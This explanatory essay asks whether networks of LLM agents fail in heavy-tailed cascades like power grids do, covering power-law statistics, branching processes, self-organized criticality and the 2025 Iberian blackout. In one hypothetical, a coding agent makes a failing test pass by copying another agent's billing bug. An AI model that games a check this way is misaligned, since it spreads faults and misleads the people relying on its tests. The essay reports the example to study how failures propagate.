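# Do networks of interacting AI agents produce heavy-tailed cascading failures?

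## What a heavy-tailed cascade is and how to recognise one

A cascade is a chain of failures in which earlier failures help to cause later ones. In a power grid, for example, the loss of one line can overload its neighbours, and in banking, one bank's default can bring down its creditors. In some of these networks, most cascades stay small but a few spread very far, and these large ones occur much more often than a bell curve would suggest. Statisticians call such a distribution of sizes heavy-tailed. An operator who has seen only small failures in such a network has little idea how bad the worst one will be.

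Programs that run on large language models (LLMs) now form networks too, and whether these networks fail in the same way is an open question. The answer depends largely on how one defines and measures a cascade.

### LLM agents and the links between them

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, uses tools and reads the results in a loop. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes the software around the model, which has parts that turn the model's text into actions, feed observations back to it, and give it outside tools and some form of memory. The paper also explains why such agents make unexpected errors. An agent may do expert work on one task and fail at an easier, related one, a small change in wording can alter its behaviour, and the same input can lead to different actions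 because the model samples its output at random.

An agent ecosystem consists of many LLM agents, often with different owners, whose outputs or actions become inputs to one another. Most obviously, agents send each other messages. They also delegate work. An "orchestrator" agent splits a job into parts and hands them to specialised agents, which usually cannot see the whole task and so cannot tell if the split was wrong. Agents also share files and memory, so a false entry in a customer database may mislead another agent a week later. They share resources too, so if one agent buys heavily in a market, the price moves and the others respond.

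Links of this last kind are easy to overlook because the agents don't address each other. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had large populations of LLM agents recommend unfamiliar songs. Some agents could see how many recommendations each song already had, and this was enough to set off runaway cascades, in which the collective choice drifted away from the songs' own appeal.

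### Three ways for many agents to fail at once

Forty of a company's thousand agents could fail on the same day without any connection between the failures. If each agent independently has a 4% chance of failing on a given day, the average is forty failures a day, with a standard deviation of about six, and a hundred would practically never happen. *World Model Science* (Song and Cai, 2026) uses the same reasoning as a baseline for a single agent on a long task. If every step carries an independent error probability ε, the chance of at least one error in H steps is 1 − (1 − ε)^H. At an error rate of 1% per step, a 100-step task has a 63% chance of containing an error, so frequent failure on long tasks is not a sign of a cascade.

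The forty failures may also be a cascade. One agent misreads a graph in a financial report and passes on the wrong figure. The next agent builds a forecast on that figure, a third orders stock to match the forecast, and so on. Reid and colleagues call this a cascading reliability failure, and they attribute it to LLM agents' tendency to accept each other's output without the sanity check that a person might make.

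In a common-cause failure, many parts fail together because of one shared fault, without passing the failure to each other. For example, all forty agents might run on the same model, which misreads a new date format that each agent meets in its own work that morning. Reid and colleagues call it "monoculture collapse" when agents on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs.

Safety engineers distinguished cascading failures from common-cause failures long before LLM agents existed. *A question about ISO26262* (Haworth, 2017) quotes the road-vehicle standard, which defines a cascading failure as the failure of one element "causing another element or elements of the same item to fail". *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* (Rausand and Lundteigen) recommends a 1980 definition of common-cause failures that requires them to be "first-in-line", which excludes any failure produced by a cascade.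 The US nuclear regulator (NRC) counts an event as common-cause only if the components share both a single cause and a coupling mechanism, meaning whatever exposes them all to that cause. For agents, a shared model or web page would qualify as a coupling mechanism.

A cascade and a common-cause failure can look much alike in a log, with many agents in error within a short time. An investigator can tell them apart by cutting the links between agents, or by finding a comparable group that never had any. Cutting the links stops a cascade, but a common-cause failure continues because it does not spread along them. The two also need different remedies. Isolating agents does little against a shared fault, and neither do backup agents that run on the same model. The international engineering vocabulary, in Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015), notes that such failures make redundancy less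 effective. Mixed cases will be common in practice. For example, a shared fault can trip ten agents at once, and each of them can then start a cascade.

### What to count as size

Cascade size is how far one cascade spread, measured in a stated unit such as agents affected, steps in error, customers cut off or money lost. The choice of unit can determine whether cascade sizes have a heavy tail. In an ecosystem of 500 agents, a cascade can affect at most 500 agents, but the money lost has no such limit, so the same incidents may have a heavy tail when measured in dollars but not in agents.

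Measuring a cascade also requires a rule for where it begins and ends. Song and Cai study cascades within single agents. At each step, they compute an error by comparing the state of the world implied by the agent's record with the true state. They define an "avalanche" as an unbroken run of steps in which the error stays above a fixed threshold, and its size as the sum of the errors over the run. Lowering the threshold can merge two short avalanches into one long one, so they fix it before they look at outcomes.

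*Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, 2026) studies groups of 8 to 512 agents and tracks "claims", the intermediate outputs that agents produce and then refer back to. A cascade consists of all the claims that descend from the same root claim. This definition tracks influence between agents well, but it counts activity rather than failure, so a very large cascade might be a long and useful discussion. A heavy tail in such data is at most indirect evidence about how failures are distributed.

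### Heavy tails and power laws

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of a very large event falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. The best-known example is the power law, in which the probability of size x is proportional to x^(−α). The number α is the tail exponent, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Real data seldom follow a power law at small sizes, so the formula applies only above some lower limit x_min:

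p(x) = ((α − 1)/x_min) · (x/x_min)^(−α)

The chance of an event of size x or larger is then (x/x_min)^(−(α−1)). With α = 2.5, doubling the size makes such events 2.8 times rarer, whether from 10 to 20 agents or from 1,000 to 2,000. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, shows that no other distribution has this property, which is why people call power laws "scale-free".

The lognormal and the truncated power law both resemble a power law and matter for agents. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. Sizes tend to follow this distribution when they are the product of many independent random factors, and over a limited range it can look almost exactly like a power law. A truncated power law multiplies x^(−α) by e^(−x/x_c), so the power law holds up to roughly the cutoff x_c, and beyond it the probability drops quickly. Every real ecosystem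 has a cutoff because agents, budgets and time are limited. Strictly speaking, a truncated power law is not heavy-tailed, since it eventually falls exponentially. When people call a finite system heavy-tailed, they mean the range below the cutoff.

We can see the difference by comparing a power law with α = 2.5 and x_min = 1 to an exponential distribution with the same mean. Newman gives the mean of a power law as x_min · (α − 1)/(α − 2), which is 3 here.

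| Cascade size | Exponential | Power law, α = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| At least the mean (3) | 37% | 19% |
| At least 10 times the mean (30) | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 164 |
| At least 100 times the mean (300) | 1 in 2.7 × 10^43 | 1 in 5,200 |

An ecosystem with a thousand cascades a day would have one of size 300 or more about every five days under the power law, and practically never under the exponential. But cascades just above the average size are more common under the exponential, so a short trial could make the power-law system look safer. If the power law has a cutoff at x_c = 100, the chance that a cascade reaches size 300 falls to about 1 in 350,000.

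### What the exponent implies for averages

If α is 2 or less, the power law has no finite mean. As Newman explains, the average of the cascades seen so far then does not reliably predict the average of the next batch, because a single enormous event can outweigh all the earlier ones. In a finite ecosystem the mean is finite but depends on the ecosystem's size. With α = 1.5 and a hard limit of L agents, the average cascade reaches √L agents, which is 10 in a trial with 100 agents and 100 in a deployment with 10,000. The trial would understate the deployment's average tenfold even if the agents were the same.

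If α is above 2 and at most 3, the mean is finite but the variance is not. Averages settle eventually, though slowly, while the standard deviation tends to keep growing as data accumulate, so a safety margin of "three standard deviations" means very little. Newman derives that the largest event also grows with the number of observations n, roughly as n^(1/(α−1)). For α = 2.5, with ten times as many cascades, the largest is about 4.6 times as large.

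A few events also account for much of the total harm. Under Newman's formulas, the largest 1% of cascades account for about 22% of the total if α = 2.5, and about 66% if α = 2.1. For an exponential distribution starting at zero, the figure is under 6%. The mean and variance are both finite only when α exceeds 3.

### How to test for a power law

The traditional way to recognise a power law is to plot the distribution with logarithmic scales on both axes and look for a straight line with slope −α. The network scientist Petter Holme, in *me and power laws* (2018), recalls judging by eye whether the line was straight.

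A straight line on a log-log plot is weak evidence of a power law, because other distributions can produce one too. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, and all three plots looked roughly straight. Fitting a line by least squares does not help much. For 10,000 whole numbers generated from a power law with an exponent of 2.5, a line fitted to the histogram gave 1.5, with an error bar too small to account for the difference. The paper proposes a four-step procedure instead, which has become standard.

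1. Choose the lower limit. For each candidate x_min, fit a power law to the data above it and measure the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the data and that of the fit (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance). Keep the x_min with the smallest gap. Too low a limit lets in data that do not follow a power law, and too high a limit throws good data away.

2. Estimate α by maximum likelihood, that is, find the exponent under which the observed sizes would have been most probable. For continuous data this gives α = 1 + n/Σ ln(x_i/x_min), where n is the number of events above the limit, with a standard error of about (α − 1)/√n. Counts of agents are whole numbers and need a different version of the formula. On the artificial whole numbers just mentioned, the continuous formula returned 4.46.

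3. Check the fit. Generate a large number of artificial data sets from the fitted model, fit each of them afresh, and record how far each one strays from its own best fit. The p-value is the share that stray further than the real data do. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less. A high p is good news here, the reverse of the usual convention.

4. Compare the power law with its rivals. Calculate how probable the data are under the power law and under, say, a lognormal, and take the logarithm of the ratio. The sign shows which of them fits better, and a second p-value shows whether the difference could be chance. If it could, the data do not settle the matter.

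Passing the third step alone is weak evidence of a power law when data are scarce, because samples of 100 or fewer data points drawn from lognormal or exponential distributions usually passed too. Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50 events above the lower limit for a usable estimate of α, and about 1,000 to locate the limit in a hard case. These numbers are easy to reach in simulations but hard to reach with incidents in deployed agent systems.

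They applied the method to 24 data sets that other researchers had thought might follow power laws, from word counts to blackouts. Seven failed the check of fit. Of the 17 that passed, only one, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*, fitted a power law well and had no plausible alternative. The lognormal was especially hard to rule out. The choice of curve matters for forecasting because two curves that agree over all observed sizes can give very different odds for an event ten times larger.

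The range of sizes is a separate check. By a common rule of thumb, a candidate power law should look straight over at least two orders of magnitude, a factor of 100, on both axes, because almost any smooth curve looks straight over a shorter range. Venkatesh and Cui followed the procedure of Clauset and colleagues and found that a truncated power law fitted better than a lognormal for all five of their measures. But their trees of delegated subtasks run only from a lower limit of 5 events to a maximum of 118, a factor of 24. Only one of the five measures, the total number of events per root claim, covers two orders of magnitude in size, running from 8 to 1,320. Every measure has at least 39,000 events in its tail, but a large sample cannot make up for a narrow range when the aim is to predict what happens beyond that range.

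How much the exact form of the tail matters depends on the purpose. As Clauset and colleagues point out, an engineer planning for rare overloads may need to know only that the tail is heavy. The exact form matters when someone wants to infer from it what mechanism produced the failures.

### Spread, heavy tails and self-organized criticality

The statement that AI agents "fail like power grids" contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

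The weakest claim is that failures spread from agent to agent. An experimenter can test it by planting an error in one agent and watching the others, both with the links between agents in place and with them cut. A positive result doesn't show how large the cascades get. If each failure directly causes half a further failure on average (a branching ratio of 0.5), failures do spread, but a chain contains only two failures on average, including the first, and very long chains are extremely rare.

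Testing whether cascades are heavy-tailed requires the sizes of many cascades and the statistical procedure above. Evidence that failures spread between agents does not establish a heavy tail, which can also arise without any spread. For example, if a few models served most agents and hundreds of others served a handful each, faults in single models would cause a few very large failures and many small ones, even if no failure passed from one agent to another.

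The strongest claim is self-organized criticality (SOC), the hypothesis that a slowly driven system moves by its own dynamics to its critical point, which separates cascades that die out from cascades that can grow without limit. Holme's *me and power laws* summarises the reasoning. Power laws are common in nature and society. They also appear in physical systems at phase transitions, with exponents that do not depend on the details of the material, so phase transitions might explain the other power laws too. But a phase transition happens at only one point, and nobody tunes a forest or a market to that point. Under SOC, the system would reach it without tuning.

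A power law in the data is not enough to establish self-organised criticality (SOC). Newman reports the conventional view that many mechanisms produce power laws and that SOC is only one candidate. An agent system might also sit near its critical point because of how many subtasks its designers let each agent delegate. To support SOC, researchers would have to start the same system once well below its critical point and once well above it, leave the settings alone, and see it reach the critical point both times.

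## Mathematical models that generate heavy-tailed cascades

The simplest model of a cascade is the branching process, which mathematicians first used to model populations. One failure directly causes a random number of others, each of those does the same, and the cascade ends when a round produces no new failures. The branching ratio, m, is the average number of failures that one failure directly causes.

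*A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (Russo, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of one coding agent's failure causing another's. An agent rewrites a billing function and wrongly leaves out the last day of the billing period. A second agent, working in the same file, adds a function for the length of the period. Its test fails against the faulty code, so it makes the test pass by leaving out the last day too. Undoing the first change no longer repairs the program, because the second change contains the same error. If the second agent had seen its test fail and changed nothing, the fault would not have spread, and the test failure would not count towards m.

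### Average size and the distribution of sizes

If m is 0.9, one initial failure causes 0.9 others on average, these cause 0.81, and so on. The average size of the whole cascade is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m)

which is 10 for m = 0.9 and 100 for m = 0.99. At m = 1 the sum has no limit, although every single cascade still dies out in the end. The formula also gives a way to estimate m. In a log where investigators can trace causes, m is roughly the share of failures that another failure caused, so 10,000 failures in 1,000 cascades imply m = 0.9.

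The distribution of cascade sizes depends on how the number of direct consequences varies from one failure to the next. The usual choice for this number is the Poisson distribution, which fits a failure that reaches many agents and has a small, independent chance of affecting each one. We can find the chance that a cascade contains exactly n failures by keeping a list of failures still to examine. The list starts with the first failure. Examining a failure removes it from the list and adds the failures it directly caused, and the cascade is over when the list is empty.

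If this happens after n examinations, the n failures have caused n − 1 others between them, that is, all except the initial one. Their combined number of consequences has a Poisson distribution with mean mn, so the chance that it equals n − 1 is e^(−mn) (mn)^(n−1)/(n − 1)!. But this includes sequences in which the list would have emptied too early. If we rotate a sequence by moving entries from its front to its back, exactly one of the n rotations keeps the list going until the end. We therefore divide by n:

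P(n) = e^(−mn) (mn)^(n−1)/n!

Probability theorists call this the Borel distribution. *Cascade sizes in a branching process with Gamma distributed generations* (2013) derives cascade sizes for a related process with a similar argument, using a random walk instead of the list.

For large n, Stirling's approximation of n! turns the formula into

P(n) ≈ n^(−3/2) · e^(−n/n_c)/(m√(2π)), where 1/n_c = m − 1 − ln m

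At m = 1 the exponential factor disappears, leaving a power law with a tail exponent of 3/2. *Analysis of the impact degree distribution in metabolic networks* (2011) obtains the same result for failures in metabolism. Below m = 1, the distribution is a power law with a cutoff at n_c. Close to m = 1, n_c is about 2/(1 − m)², or twice the square of the average cascade size.

| m | Average size | Cutoff n_c | Chance of reaching 100 | Chance of reaching 1,000 |
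|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 1 in 60 billion | practically none |
| 0.9 | 10 | 190 | 1.7% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 20,000 | 7% | 1.7% |
| 1 | no finite average | none | 8% | 2.5% |

As m rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the average cascade size grows tenfold, but the chance of a cascade of 1,000 failures grows about 1,700-fold. The average is therefore a poor warning signal for very large cascades.

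### How far the branching process applies to agents

The exponent of 3/2 doesn't depend on the Poisson assumption. *Crossover Behaviour In Driven Cascades* (2013) notes that the distribution of large cascades depends only on the mean and variance of the number of direct consequences. This requires a finite variance, which an ecosystem with a few very well-connected agents may lack. *Power Law Distributions of Offspring and Generation Numbers in Branching Models*, a study of earthquake aftershocks, examines the case in which this number is itself heavy-tailed with infinite variance. The exponent then depends on how heavy that tail is. Below m = 1, the first power law gives way to another power law instead of an exponential cutoff. So if a few orchestrator agents each feed thousands of others, large cascades are more likely at m = 0.9 than the table suggests.

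Russo applied a branching model to 33,105 code changes that coding agents proposed in 2,731 public repositories. Two changes are linked if they are open at the same time and modify the same file. In this model, m is the probability that a fault crosses a link multiplied by the average number of further links from the change it reaches. This average is large where a few changes have very many links, because a fault that spreads along links tends to reach those changes.

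In thirteen repositories, which contained 42.5% of all the changes, m would exceed 1 if faults crossed even one link in twenty. The records show where faults could cross but not how often they do, so the actual m in these repositories is unknown.

Networks can also collapse when the branching ratio is below 1. *The mechanistic origin of branching-driven nucleation in abrupt phase transitions* (2026) measured the ratio in simulated networks whose nodes depend on other nodes. When dependencies could span the whole network, the ratio was about 1 at the point of collapse. With shorter dependencies, some networks collapsed with an average ratio below 1, because failures concentrated in one area until the damage there was dense enough to spread outwards. *First-Order Recoverability Collapse in Self-Referential Information Decoders* (2026) presents a theoretical model of an AI system that takes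 in some of its own output. Failures add to the system's load, the resulting congestion makes further failures more likely, and the system collapses while the branching ratio is still below 1. Operators who track only the average branching ratio across an ecosystem could miss both problems.

### Above the critical point

If m is greater than 1, some cascades still die out, because the initial failure may cause no others. Let d be the probability that a cascade dies out. This happens only if every branch started by the initial failure dies out. If the number of failures that each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, then d = e^(−m(1−d)). For m = 1.5, this gives d = 0.42. The other 58% of cascades would never end in an infinite population. In a finite population, they continue until too few agents are left to fail.

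In a model ecosystem of 1,000 agents, each agent can fail only once and failures strike agents at random. When m = 1.5, the cascade dies out early in 42% of cases, after fewer than three failures on average, and nearly all other cascades reach about 580 agents. When m = 3, 6% die out early and the rest reach about 940 agents. Intermediate sizes are very rare in both cases.

The resulting distribution of cascade sizes has two peaks, one at very small sizes and one near the size of the whole system, so it is not a power law. *Self-organized model of cascade spreading* (2010) found the second peak in simulations with strong coupling between the parts. A test for power laws could therefore come back negative for the most dangerous systems.

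### The sandpile of Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld

A simple branching process produces a power law without a cutoff only at m = 1. Under self-organized criticality (SOC), a system would reach such a point without tuning. Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1987), in *Self-Organized Criticality*, introduced the idea with a computer model that later became known as the sandpile. In two dimensions, it works as follows:

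1. Each site on a square grid holds a whole number z, which we can picture as the local slope of a pile of sand.
2. If z exceeds a fixed threshold, the site topples. It loses four units, and each of its four neighbours gains one.
3. The extra unit may push a neighbour over the threshold, so that it topples in the next step, and so on. This chain is an avalanche.
4. Units that cross the edge of the grid are lost.
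5. When all toppling has stopped, the experimenter disturbs one site slightly and counts the sites that the resulting avalanche affects.

Bak and colleagues started with every site far above the threshold and let the grid settle. Avalanche sizes on a 50 × 50 grid then followed a power law with an exponent of 0.98 over two orders of magnitude. In a three-dimensional version, the exponent was 1.35. In a longer paper, *Self-organized criticality* (1988), Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld explained that a pile built from nothing, one grain at a time, should end up in the same state. Its slope increases only until avalanches of all sizes occur.

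Watkins, Pruessner and colleagues (2015), in *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality*, explain this with the average number of units per site. When the average is high, large avalanches carry many units over the edge and lower it, but when it is low, avalanches are small and remove so few units that newly added ones raise the average. With a threshold of 3, the average settles at 2.125. The grid is critical even though its average site is well below the threshold, so checking each agent's spare capacity might not reveal that an agent ecosystem was critical.

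The sandpile's exponents differ from 3/2 because the branches of an avalanche on a grid can run into each other, which cannot happen in a branching process. *Self-organization without conservation* (2009) describes a version without these collisions, the self-organized branching process. Each avalanche changes the probability that the next one spreads, and in simulations this probability settles at its critical value. An exponent of 3/2 is therefore compatible with both SOC and a branching process tuned by hand to m = 1.

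Watkins and colleagues report that most hard evidence for self-organized criticality comes from simulations. Experiments with real sandpiles found no robust power law, though experiments with rice piles found better evidence of one. They add that researchers have never fully determined the exponents of the original model.

### What self-organized criticality requires of an agent ecosystem

*Paths to Self-Organized Criticality*, by Dickman, Muñoz and colleagues, describes how to construct a system that shows self-organized criticality (SOC). The starting point is a system in which activity dies out at a low density of load and continues indefinitely at a high density. Load is added in tiny steps, only when the system is quiet, and can escape only while the system is active. The density falls when it is above the critical point, because the system is active and loses load, and rises when it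 is below, because the system is quiet and gains load. It can therefore settle only at the critical point.

The recipe contains four conditions: slow driving, fast relaxation, local thresholds, and feedback that restores the critical point.

Slow driving and fast relaxation together require new load to arrive slowly compared with the time an avalanche takes to finish. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) treats this separation of time scales as a defining property of SOC. Agents can exchange messages within seconds, so an agent ecosystem easily meets the condition if the load is permissions that operators extend every month. A busy ecosystem probably doesn't meet it if the load is incoming tasks, because new tasks arrive while earlier cascades are still running. Some cascades are also slow, for example in Russo's repositories, where changes stay open for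 days. According to Watkins and colleagues, driving a system too fast produces continuous activity in which separate avalanches can no longer be distinguished.

AI agents could plausibly have local thresholds. An agent with a limited queue takes on work until the queue is full and passes the rest to others, much like a site in the sandpile model. An agent might also accept a claim only after several others have repeated it, as in the sociologist Duncan Watts' threshold model of cascades.

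Unlike a toppling site in a sandpile, which loses the units it passes on, an agent that passes on a wrong figure keeps it and can copy it to any number of others. Dickman and colleagues' basic recipe for SOC requires a quantity that toppling conserves. They also discuss a forest-fire model without such a quantity, but it needs a second slow process, the growth of new trees, to replace those that burn. Overload, where tasks move from agent to agent, is therefore a better candidate for SOC than the spread of false information.

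Feedback is the hardest condition to meet, but operators could provide it. For example, a company might give its agents more autonomy after every quiet week, by adding agents or dropping an approval step, and reduce it after each serious incident. The OPA model of power grids relies on a similar balance between growing demand and the upgrades that follow blackouts.

Whether this would count as self-organization depends partly on the definition. Dickman and colleagues regard it as tuning by hand if someone adjusts a parameter according to whether the system is active, and they compare that person to a "baby-sitter". One could answer that the operators are part of the system. Dickman and colleagues raise the same issue about the sandpile, where someone has to wait for quiet before adding a grain. A constant trickle of sand could replace this person, but its rate would still have to be tuned,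 because the trickle must be infinitely slow.

Even if we count the operators as part of the system, their feedback need not bring m to 1. Suppose an ecosystem has 1,000 cascades a day and its operators pull back whenever one reaches 1,000 failures. By the branching formula, a cascade that large occurs about every 100 days at m = 0.9 and every ten days at m = 0.92. If the operators add autonomy every quiet week, m would probably stay around these values, where the cutoff in cascade size is only 200 to 300 failures. More tolerant operators would end up with m closer to 1. The size of their corrections also matters. Dickman and colleagues note that a system that changes in large steps jumps back and forth across the critical point without settling there, so a company that shuts everything down after an incident would not produce SOC.

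Selection among agents is another possible source of feedback. *Self-Organization to the Edge of Ergodicity Breaking in a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates a population of simple adaptive agents and repeatedly replaces the most extreme one. The population settles near a branching ratio of 1, which shows that replacing agents can lead to a critical point. To measure how a disturbance spreads, the simulation runs two identical copies with the same random numbers, changes one agent's action in one copy, and counts the agents whose later actions differ. Experimenters could do the same with LLM agents if they controlled the random sampling. However, the simulated agents are far simpler than LLM agents, and companies are not known to use this replacement rule.

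*First-Order Recoverability Collapse in Self-Referential Information Decoders* concludes, by contrast, that cascades in its model become scale-free only if almost all of the system's input is its own output, and that nothing in the model moves the system towards that condition.

The most direct experiments so far concern errors within single agents. Song and Cai put agents under different levels of stress in a puzzle with 64 steps. The rate of collapse rose sharply with stress, and the stress level predicted collapse with a score of 0.979, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Stress that arose naturally predicted later failure only modestly. These results fit a system with a threshold, but they are not evidence that agents drift towards the threshold on their own, because the experimenters set the stress.

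### Highly optimized tolerance

Good engineering can also produce heavy tails. Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, use the example of a forest on a 32 × 32 grid, where a spark lands on one site and the fire burns all the trees connected to it. The forester wants as many trees as possible to survive on average, and can leave sites empty as firebreaks. The best plan is to concentrate firebreaks where sparks are common, which leaves large unbroken stands of trees where sparks are rare. Most fires are therefore small, but a few are very large.

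In a simplified calculation, firebreaks divide a region into square cells with sides of length L. If sparks land at a rate p per unit of area, the expected loss per unit of area is proportional to pL², since each spark burns one cell. The cost of the firebreaks per unit of area is proportional to 1/L. The sum of the two is smallest when L³ is proportional to 1/p, so the best cell area is proportional to p^(−2/3). Where sparks are 1,000 times rarer, the best cell area is 100 times larger.

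Carlson and Doyle found power-law tails for several spark distributions, including thin-tailed ones such as the Gaussian. The tails also appeared over a range of tree densities, without the forest having to pass through a critical state.

Operators of agents face a similar choice. Sandboxes, tests and human approval take time and money, so a sensible company puts them where failures are common. Rare kinds of failure can then spread the furthest. When agents have many owners, each owner protects its own agents and nobody optimizes the whole system. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) models this situation with a forest divided among self-interested players.

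An experimenter can tell highly optimized tolerance from SOC by changing the triggers or a small part of the system. Carlson and Doyle calculate that if sparks land evenly on a forest designed for a Gaussian pattern of sparks, large fires become more common than small ones. In a random forest at its critical density, the distribution of fire sizes is the same wherever the sparks land. Removing a single section of firebreak also lets fire through in the designed forest, while small changes to the random forest do not change the distribution. The equivalent test for agents would be to introduce kinds of faults the operators had not planned for, or to remove one approval step. A drastic change in the distribution of cascade sizes would point to highly optimized tolerance, and little change would be more consistent with SOC.

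### Cumulative advantage

Venkatesh and Cui propose that the heavy tails in their agent groups come from cumulative advantage, meaning that whatever is already large grows faster. In their model, an agent picks an earlier claim to work on with a probability proportional to x^β, where x is the amount of activity the claim has already attracted. A positive β makes claims with more activity more likely to be picked, while a β of 0 gives every claim the same chance.

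The simplest case, β = 1, leads to a power law. Suppose each action starts a new claim with probability a, and otherwise adds to an existing claim in proportion to its activity. After t actions, a claim with activity x gains (1 − a)x/t per action on average, so a claim that began at action s has grown to about (t/s)^(1−a). Because new claims begin at a steady rate, the share of claims larger than x is about x^(−1/(1−a)), which corresponds to a tail exponent of

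α = 1 + 1/(1 − a)

If one action in five starts a new claim, α is 2.25. It is always above 2 in this model, whereas critical branching gives 1.5.

Venkatesh and Cui's theory combines cumulative advantage with a branching process near its critical point. Their five measures had exponents between 2.16 and 2.71, closer to those that cumulative advantage produces. Venkatesh and Cui also found that claims with more past activity attracted more new activity, and that this effect grew with the number of agents. The exponents give little support to the branching process but don't rule it out, because exponents depend on the details of a model.

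The mechanism can also give common-cause failures a heavy tail if developers prefer tools that are already popular and a few tools end up in very many agents.

To distinguish cumulative advantage from SOC, an experimenter could hide past activity from the agents or assign claims to them at random. If popularity drives the heavy tail, either change should make the tail much thinner. Under cumulative advantage, the oldest claims or tools should also be the largest on average. In a sandpile, earlier avalanches have no such advantage, because an avalanche's size depends on the state of the pile when it begins.

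### Mixtures of different conditions

A heavy tail can also appear when an analyst pools data from systems that are not alike. Suppose incident records come from many separate deployments, each with its own branching ratio, and these ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Averaging the Borel distribution over them gives approximately

P(n) ≈ 1/(2n²)

The pooled distribution is a power law with an exponent of 2 and no cutoff, even though the distribution for each deployment with m below 1 has a cutoff. In the pooled data, about 1 cascade in 2,000 reaches 1,000 failures, and almost all of these come from the 10% of deployments with m above 0.9.

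A single deployment can produce the same pattern if m changes over time. Watkins and colleagues list this mechanism, known as "sweeping of an instability", among the alternatives to SOC. The operators described above could create such a mixture in their own records by repeatedly extending and cutting back their agents' autonomy.

Cascades may differ in their triggers as well as in the systems they spread through. *Scale-Free Cascading Failures* proves that in a class of models based on power networks, cascades that split the network can inherit a heavy tail from the sizes of its inputs.

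To check for a mixture, an analyst can group the cascades by deployment, software version and period, and fit each group separately. If the heavy tail comes from mixing, most groups will show an exponential cutoff at a modest size. Under self-organized criticality (SOC), the power law should remain within each group, and its cutoff should grow with the number of agents.

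## What blackout records show

Power grids are the standard example of a network with heavy-tailed failures, and utilities and regulators have recorded blackouts for decades. Researchers still disagree about why blackout sizes are heavy-tailed, and one of the main explanations doesn't require long chains of failures.

### How one outage leads to the next

When a transmission line fails, its power immediately shifts to other paths. If this overloads a second line, a protective relay disconnects it (the line "trips"), and the power shifts again. The physics of power flow determines which lines receive the extra load, so the next line to trip may be some distance from the first.

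*Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart, 2020) gives a small example, shown here with concrete numbers. A city uses 1,000 MW. It generates 250 MW itself and imports 150 MW from each of five plants. Four of the plants have a main line to the city. The fifth has only a thin line to each of the other four, so its power reaches the city through them. Each thin line carries 37.5 MW and each main line carries 187.5 MW, in both cases 90% of capacity.

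Now one main line fails. The plant behind it can send out its 150 MW only through its thin line, which can carry 42 MW. That line trips, and the plant is cut off. The fifth plant then has three thin lines left for its 150 MW. Each would have to carry 50 MW, which is over the 42 MW limit, so all three trip and the fifth plant is cut off too. The remaining main lines are within their limits, so the cascade stops. The city has lost 300 MW in total.

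The outcome depended heavily on how close the lines were to their limits. If the operators had kept every line at 70% of its limit, each plant would have supplied 117 MW. After the first plant was lost, the three thin lines would have carried 39 MW each and held. The city would have lost 117 MW.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Continental Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply on 28 April 2025, about 25,600 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal according to Digital Substation, a trade publication. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) contrasts this event with more usual blackouts, such as Italy's in 2003, in which power lines tripped one after another. In Spain, generators disconnected because the voltage was too high.

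Voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. A surplus of it in an area raises the voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from the European association of grid operators, gives the main steps of the collapse, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* adds detail from the full report:

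1. Between 12:03 and 12:22, power and voltage swung back and forth in two episodes. Operators damped the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines within Spain. Both measures tended to raise the voltage, because a lightly loaded line can produce more reactive power than it absorbs.
2. From 12:32:00, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. These plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so they now absorbed less and the voltage rose.
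3. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada tripped on overvoltage, which disconnected 355 MW of generation.
4. At 12:33:16, 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz. Another 928 MW followed in five provinces within about two seconds.
5. At 12:33:19, the peninsula began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe. Automatic load shedding worked as designed but did not stop the collapse. The last link to France disconnected at 12:33:24.

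Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, explain the feedback through reactive power, which plants absorb to hold voltage down. The 500 MW reduction removed about 100 Mvar of this absorption, and the Granada trip removed another 165 Mvar. Each plant that disconnected to protect itself from high voltage therefore raised the voltage for the plants that remained.

This event broadly fits the overload picture, since components have a threshold and each one that drops out pushes the rest closer to theirs. But the stress was voltage rather than line load, and it spread because the plants that dropped out stopped providing a service to the grid. Lightly loaded lines, which stop an overload cascade, made this one worse. An operator who watched only for overloaded lines would have seen little wrong. The voltage on the 400 kV side of the Granada transformer was also within the normal range,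 at 417.9 kV, but the relay that tripped was measuring the other side.

An agent ecosystem could have the same weakness if agents check each other's work. Suspending an agent that makes errors would also remove a checker, so more errors would get past the remaining checkers.

The thresholds were also unusually close together. Power Magazine reports that Spanish rules allowed the 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some plants had relays set to disconnect them below the required voltage. Many plants could therefore reach their limits at almost the same time.

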